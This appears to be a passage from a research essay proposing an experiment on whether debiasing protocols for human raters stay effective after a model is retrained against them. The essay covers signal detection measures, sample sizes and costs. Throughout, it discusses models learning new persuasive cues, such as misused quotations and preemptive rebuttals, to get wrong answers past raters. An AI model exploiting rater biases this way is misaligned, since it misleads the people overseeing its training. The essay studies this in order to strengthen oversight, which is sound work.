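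The correct side also needs evidence that the wrong side can't fake. Khan and colleagues expect debate to fail without something like their marked quotations, because a debater could otherwise invent a story in which its answer is right. A genuine quotation can still mislead, but the opponent can quote the next line. Some correct answers have no argument simple enough for a person to follow, and Bowman says this kind of debate can't help with those. Just reading a 900-word debate at 250 words a minute also takes more than three and a half minutes, which is longer than the rater has.

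Bowman also worries that judges may have blind spots that practice cannot remove. Irving's proposal for debates that tolerate some human errors is one response. A blind spot that both debaters can exploit may do limited harm, since its effects partly cancel. It is more dangerous when it favours one side. A preference for agreement does this, because only one debater can tell the rater that her existing view is right. The evidence here is mildly reassuring. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many had firm views. Both people with mainstream beliefs and sceptics judged more accurately with debate than with a single adviser. Among people with mainstream beliefs who stayed wrong, the single adviser also raised confidence more than debate did (20.0% against 9.9%).

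## An experiment that could decide the question

None of the studies described so far trained a model on the judgments of raters using a debiasing protocol and then measured how many of the model's wrong answers raters using that protocol still accepted. A laboratory could run this experiment with a small open model and a few hundred raters.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made the general case for experiments of this kind. They argued that whether people judge well enough to train AI systems is a question about human reasoning that only experiments with people can answer. They also wanted to know whether debiasing could make people better judges of debates between AI systems. Language models couldn't yet argue well enough, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters.

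They also explained why debaters must learn to win before the test begins. If researchers picked debaters at random, the honest ones might win only because the liars had no practice, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that judges can spot lies. Training first adds time and expense, because a change of task can mean finding or training new debaters. A language model is easier to train than a human debater, but each new protocol still needs a model trained against it before the test.

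### Three conditions

The researchers start with one model and collect two sets of judgments on its answers, one from ordinary raters and one from raters who follow the protocol. They train a reward model on each set, then train a separate copy of the original model against each reward model. New raters then judge both copies' answers to questions that neither copy saw in training.

| Condition | Who judges | Which answers |
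|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary raters | From the model trained against ordinary raters |
| B | Debiased raters | The same answers as in A |
| C | Debiased raters | From the model trained against debiased raters |

Each letter also stands for the false positive rate in that condition. The gain on fixed answers is A − B, the gain after retraining is A − C, and the share of the gain retained is (A − C)/(A − B).

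Suppose, for illustration, that raters accept 70% of the wrong answers in A, 45% in B and 62% in C. The protocol then reduces acceptance of wrong answers by 25 percentage points on fixed answers but by only 8 after retraining, so 32% of the gain remains. A study with only A and B would make the protocol look about three times as useful as it is.

The share retained is above 100% if the new wrong answers are easier to catch than the old ones. It is negative if the new answers fool debiased raters more often than the old ones fooled ordinary raters. When the gain on fixed answers is close to zero, the share is unreliable because dividing by a small number magnifies measurement errors, so researchers should report both gains alongside it.

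The experiment could easily include a fourth group of ordinary raters who judge the answers from condition C. If ordinary raters accept fewer of these answers than of the old ones, while debiased raters accept more, then training has probably fitted the answers to the protocol, even if nobody can say which feature is responsible.

Both models should get equal training effort, which researchers could define in several ways. They could use the same KL penalty for both, but this could leave the two models at different distances from the original. They could instead compare the models at the same KL divergence, at several levels, because a protocol's benefit can vary with the amount of optimization. They could also train both models until approval stops rising, as a company might.

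The reward models also need checking. Debiased raters' verdicts may depend more on details of the story, which would make them harder to predict. If a reward model predicts them badly, training against it would only weakly optimize the answers for those raters' approval, and the protocol would seem durable only because it hadn't been seriously tested. Researchers should report how well each reward model predicts new verdicts from its own group of raters, and whether that group's approval rose during training.

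### Which questions to use

Irving and Askell say that in a good task, the researchers know the true answer, the false answer is plausible, and the judge can check some facts but not everything. They admit that meeting one of these requirements can make another harder to meet, and they suggest running several different experiments.

The two tasks that Wen and colleagues used meet most of the requirements. For the stories, three to five readers without a time limit determined the right answer, and the wrong option was the one with the most votes. For the programs, people wrote an average of 34 tests per problem. Using both would show whether a result differs between raters who read and raters who can run code.

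Both the model and the reward model must receive the whole story. According to Chandna and colleagues, they did not in the original experiment. The model must also be able to learn to find the right answers, or the experiment would favour the substitution view from the start. But if it already answers nearly everything correctly, there will be too few wrong answers to judge. Researchers should sort the questions by difficulty in advance, using the original model's success rate, because a protocol could easily keep working on questions the model can learn to answer but fail on the rest.

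The letters attached to the options also shouldn't hint at which answer is correct. Recchia and colleagues made A the correct option for exactly half of the questions their model got right and exactly half of those it got wrong. This is worth copying because a trained model can become biased toward one letter.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

A protocol can lower the false positive rate by making raters reject more of everything. Signal detection theory separates this from a real improvement in judgement. It treats each verdict as a decision about whether the signs of an error are strong enough to reject the answer, and describes raters with two numbers:

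d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well raters tell wrong answers from correct ones, and is zero if they reject both equally often. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of an error raters want before they reject an answer, so a lower c means they reject more readily.

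In the invented example, debiased raters reject 55% of the wrong answers in condition B, while ordinary raters reject 30% in condition A. Two very different protocols could produce this gain:

| Raters | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Debiased, with better judgement | 55% | 10% | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Debiased, only more suspicious | 55% | 26% | 0.76 | 0.25 |

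The false positive rate is 45% in both debiased groups. But the suspicious raters are no better than ordinary raters at telling wrong answers from correct ones, and they reject more than twice as many correct answers.

This does happen with AI judges. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks the assistant claimed to have made. The judges caught at least 99% of the errors however detailed the account was. But as it grew longer, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible judge rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Two of the five judges hardly changed. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was always visible, so the study doesn't show how the judges would handle hidden errors. Someone who looked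 only at the errors caught would have missed the increase in wrongly rejected recommendations. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar point about people who decide with AI help, arguing that measures of accuracy and reliance can miss a shift in how much evidence they demand.

An "unsure" option can hide the same problem. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found that telling AI judges to ignore presentation can suppress a bias but also make them worse at telling good answers from poorer ones. Some of the ties the judges then declared were justified, but others were between answers that differed in quality. If "unsure" counts as a rejection, a protocol that only makes raters hesitate will appear to reduce false positives. Researchers should report "unsure" verdicts separately from rejections, with one count for correct answers and another for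 wrong ones.

After retraining, d′ and c need more careful interpretation. Raters in A and B see the same answers, so any difference in c comes from the raters. Raters in B and C use the same procedure but see different answers, so a difference in c may come from the answers. If training makes every answer more persuasive, whether correct or wrong, debiased raters might reject 38% of wrong answers instead of 55%, and 4% of correct ones instead of 10%. Their d′ would still be 1.41. Most of the reduction in false positives from debiasing would be lost, even though the raters could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones as well as before. The company could recover some of that reduction by accepting only answers that raters were more confident about, at least until the next round of training.

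If raters gave their confidence on a five-point scale, researchers could test this directly by recalculating the rates for stricter and looser standards of acceptance. They could also test whether raters know when they are likely to be wrong, which psychologists measure with meta-d′, on the same scale as d′. If meta-d′ fell much further than d′ after retraining, raters' confidence would have become a poorer guide to their mistakes. For this to work, raters' pay has to reward honest reports of confidence, and Wen and colleagues deliberately used a pay scheme that did not.

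The results should also report each model's accuracy. Suppose the model trained against ordinary raters is wrong on 50% of questions, and the one trained against debiased raters on 40%. With the invented false positive rates, wrong answers that raters accept make up 35% of all answers in A, 22.5% in B and 25% in C. By this count the protocol keeps 80% of its benefit, even though it keeps only 32% of the gain in false positives. A company can use the share of accepted errors to see how often its raters will approve a wrong answer, and the false positive rate to judge how far to trust them when the model is wrong. The false positive rates should still be calculated only from questions that both models get wrong.

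### Looking for new cues

To find out whether the model has switched cues, researchers have to measure the cues in answers from the original model and from both trained copies. For the story questions, a reasonable list would be:

- the length of the answer and the number of confident phrases
- how many quotations it contains, how many match the story word for word, and how many actually support the answer
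- how many objections it raises and dismisses before the rater could think of them

Software can count words and match quotations, but people should judge whether a quotation supports an answer. They should have plenty of time and not know which model wrote the answer.

The substitution view predicts that wrong answers from condition C will contain fewer confident phrases and more misused quotations or ready-made rebuttals. More quotations overall would be weak evidence for this view, since a model that reads the story more carefully will also quote it more. The durability view predicts that the added quotations will mostly support the answer.

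A cue can become more common without influencing anyone, so researchers also need to test whether it changes raters' verdicts, which they can do by editing some answers to add or remove only that cue. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) does something similar with AI judges, adding invented citations, assertive phrases or professional formatting to wrong answers. In some of these tests, it also makes the correct answers plainer or less confident. Changing both answers at once makes a bias easier to detect, but changing one thing at a time is better for estimating how much a single cue affects verdicts.

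Raters could also judge each claim in an answer separately, which would show whether they had missed, for example, that a quotation was invented or that a genuine one was irrelevant. A different group of raters should do this, because judging an answer claim by claim is itself a debiasing procedure. Researchers might also train a model on data from psychology experiments to predict which claims will exploit a bias, then use it to look for cues that nobody had listed. Nobody yet knows how well such a model would recognise misleading persuasion in ordinary prose, so researchers would need to check its predictions against how raters behave.

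### Ruling out other explanations

The protocol takes time, and extra time alone may improve ratings, so all groups should have the same time limit. If debiased raters get an extra minute for writing, the other raters should get an extra minute too. A more demanding control would also ask ordinary raters to be as careful and fair as possible, because the protocol is only worth using if it works better than that simple request.

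The final test should use different raters from those whose verdicts trained the reward models. Researchers should assign these raters to conditions at random, give them equal practice and run all the conditions over the same weeks, so that the effects of practice or boredom aren't mistaken for an effect of retraining. Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or see the same question twice.

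Questions about the cues must come after the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) waited until participants had decided before asking whether they had noticed any bias, so that the question would not prompt them to look for it.

The analysis should treat the questions as a random sample, as it treats the raters, because a result can depend on which questions are used. Recchia and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for differences between people and between questions. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.85 for questions and 0.29 for people. If AI raters are similar, adding questions will improve the experiment more than adding people.

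Two models trained the same way from different random starting points may pick up different habits, so a single run per condition can't show that the protocol caused the difference between A and C. Three runs per condition would give at least a rough idea of the variation. Training another model with a reward for true correctness would also help, by showing how far the false positive rate could fall under the same training if raters made no mistakes.

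### How many judgements it takes

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in the false positive rate from 50% to 40%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power), the number of judgements of wrong answers in each condition is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6] / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

This assumes that the judgements are independent. But some raters are more gullible than others, so twenty judgements from one person carry less information than one judgement each from twenty people. If each rater judges m wrong answers, and judgements by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the researchers need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgements. With 20 wrong answers per rater and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95, and they need about 750 judgements.

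Judgements of the same answer are also correlated, which raises the number needed. If three people judge each answer and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2, each condition needs about 900 judgements of wrong answers, which means 300 wrong answers and 45 raters who judge 20 each. Each rater also needs to judge about 20 correct answers. At three minutes per answer, all 40 would take two hours.

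Finding 300 wrong answers may be hard. After Chandna and colleagues repaired the story task, their trained model was wrong only 28% of the time, so getting 300 wrong answers would require about 1,070 new questions. Questions that both models get wrong are even rarer.

Even this sample gives only a rough estimate of the share retained. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval around 32% would run from about 8% to 56%, before allowing for differences between training runs. Halving its width would take four times as many judgements. Showing that the gain has shrunk (62% versus 45%) takes about 130 independent judgements per condition, but showing that some of it remains (62% versus 70%) takes about 550. A small study could therefore miss the remaining 8 points and wrongly report that retraining had eliminated the gain.

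These formulas are only a starting point. Recchia and colleagues used a simulation to plan their study, and estimated that 106 people answering 48 questions each would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8%. A simulation of this experiment could include the raters, the answers and the training runs at once.

Liu and colleagues wrote debates about detective stories, then made one side wordier, more reliant on jargon, more fallacious or better at anchoring the judge. Across 369 participants, these changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimated effects of the separate techniques were similar, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but the sample was too small for any of them to be statistically significant. A study that split its raters among accountability, justification and consider-the-opposite protocols would have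 the same problem.

It therefore makes sense to begin with a combined protocol. Researchers would tell raters at the start that a reviewer whose opinions they don't know may ask them about any verdict. Before each verdict, raters would write down the best evidence against the model's answer. If the combination has a lasting effect, researchers can use a separate training run for each part to find out which is responsible. Otherwise, testing the parts separately can probably wait.

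### Starting with simulated raters

Before hiring anyone, researchers could run all three conditions with language models as raters and best-of-n selection in place of training. The model would write 64 answers to each question, and an AI judge would pick the one it scored highest, once with ordinary instructions and once with the protocol. Other AI judges would then give the verdicts for A, B and C. This could take days instead of months, and would expose badly worded instructions or measures that don't work.

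We would learn little about people from the results, though. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared debiasing methods for five AI judges on a fixed set of 400 items. Five combinations of judge and method significantly improved agreement with the benchmark's verdicts, by 4.5 to 11.5 points. But three judges preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o had no clear preference. A developer who tested a protocol on only one of these judges could reach the wrong conclusion about the others, and even more easily about human raters. A language model also has no shift to finish and no supervisor to answer to, so telling it to feel accountable may have no effect, or a quite different effect from the one it has on a person.

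Simulated raters with fixed settings may err more consistently than people do, which could make a protocol look too weak. But using best-of-n could make it look too strong, because training can produce new tricks that best-of-n can't. A protocol that does badly in this first stage is probably not worth an expensive trial, but one that does well still needs the trial.

A useful intermediate step would be to have people judge the answers that the AI judges selected. Liu and colleagues did something similar. They tested their altered debates on six language models and kept only those that moved at least one model's verdict towards the altered side and none away from it. The debates they kept also influenced people, but they didn't compare these with debates that had failed the screening, so the study can't show that the screening helped.

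### Repeating the training

One round of retraining shows only how the model first responds. Over a few rounds, the model may find a weakness in the protocol, or the protocol may become more effective as new verdicts train the reward model to recognize the latest tricks. Kirchner and colleagues saw something like both effects with their AI verifier.

A company that retrains regularly also cares about the total loss over many rounds. If each round preserved 80% of the remaining gain, about half would be left after three rounds and a tenth after ten. If the loss stopped after the first round, the company would keep 80%, so the result of the first retraining would be the same in both cases.

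Researchers should plan for at least three rounds and have debiased raters judge the newest answers in each. The model trained against ordinary raters should go through the same number of rounds, or the comparison will mix the effect of the protocol with that of extra training. Three rounds may not settle whether the gain would eventually disappear, but if the changes were large enough to measure, they would distinguish a steady decline from an early one that levels off.

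### What the results would mean

The false positive rates below are invented, and condition A is always 70%.

| B | C | What else changed | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 47% | The model became more accurate and its cues weaker | The durability view is right |
| 45% | 68% | Accuracy stayed flat and misused quotations became common | The substitution view is right |
| 45% | 62% | The model became more accurate | There are fewer wrong answers, but the rest are more persuasive than a fixed test would suggest |
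| 45% | 45% | Raters reject 26% of correct answers instead of 10%, and d′ is unchanged | The protocol mainly makes raters suspicious |
| 68% | 50% | The model became more accurate | A study on fixed answers would have missed most of the benefit |
| 45% | 78% | Accuracy stayed flat | Wrong answers fool debiased raters more often than they fooled ordinary raters before |
| 45% | 46% | Debiased raters' approval never rose in training | The training failed, so the durability view remains untested |

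Researchers should write down in advance which results would support each view. They might decide that a retained share above two thirds supports durability and one below a third supports substitution. The worked example's interval of 8% to 56% would then rule out a share above two thirds, but it would not show whether the share was below a third or between the two thresholds.

Averages can hide differences between raters. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would amplify a judge's existing ability, helping people above some threshold and misleading people below it. They call this only an intuition, but it could also apply here. If a protocol kept its whole gain with the best third of raters and lost it with the others, a company would do better to choose its raters carefully than to abandon the protocol.

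They also expected comparisons to carry over to future AI systems better than absolute results. If the share retained is 32% for one small model on science fiction stories, it will probably be different for a much larger model on medical questions. But if consider-the-opposite repeatedly kept working longer than a justification requirement on several tasks, a company would have a reason to try it first.

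### Cost and debriefing

Most of the raters' time would go into the verdicts used in training. Wen and colleagues trained their task-specific reward model on 8,525 examples. At three minutes each, that many verdicts would take 426 hours, and the experiment needs two sets, one from ordinary raters and one from debiased raters. The final test, with four groups of 45 raters, would add 360 hours. One round would therefore take about 1,200 hours of raters' time, eight times as much as Wen and colleagues' whole human study.

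At the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid, this comes to nearly $22,000. Chandna and colleagues needed about eight A100 processors for three days per run, so six runs at an assumed $2 per processor-hour would cost $7,000. Three rounds would come to about $86,000, not counting researchers' salaries, recruitment fees or failed runs. A university group might struggle to pay this, but it is a small sum for a company that already buys ratings. Using fewer training verdicts would save money but weaken the optimization that the experiment is supposed to test.

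Before participants consent, researchers should tell them that some answers will be wrong and may be persuasive. Researchers don't have to tell them which cues are under study. The accountability notice should also be true. If it says that a reviewer may ask about any verdict, a reviewer should call some of the raters, chosen at random.

Afterwards, participants should learn which answers were wrong and see the evidence for the correct ones. If the same people may return or could talk to later participants, this debriefing should wait until every round is over, because feedback on their mistakes would train them in a way the protocol doesn't. Waiting does no harm if the questions are about a fictional captain, but someone might act on a false belief about surgery or contract law. For subjects like these, researchers should correct the errors straight away and recruit new raters for the next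 round.

If raters earn more for correct verdicts, those who happen to judge the most misleading answers will earn less for the same work. The researchers can make up the difference with a bonus at the end, when it can no longer affect anyone's verdicts.
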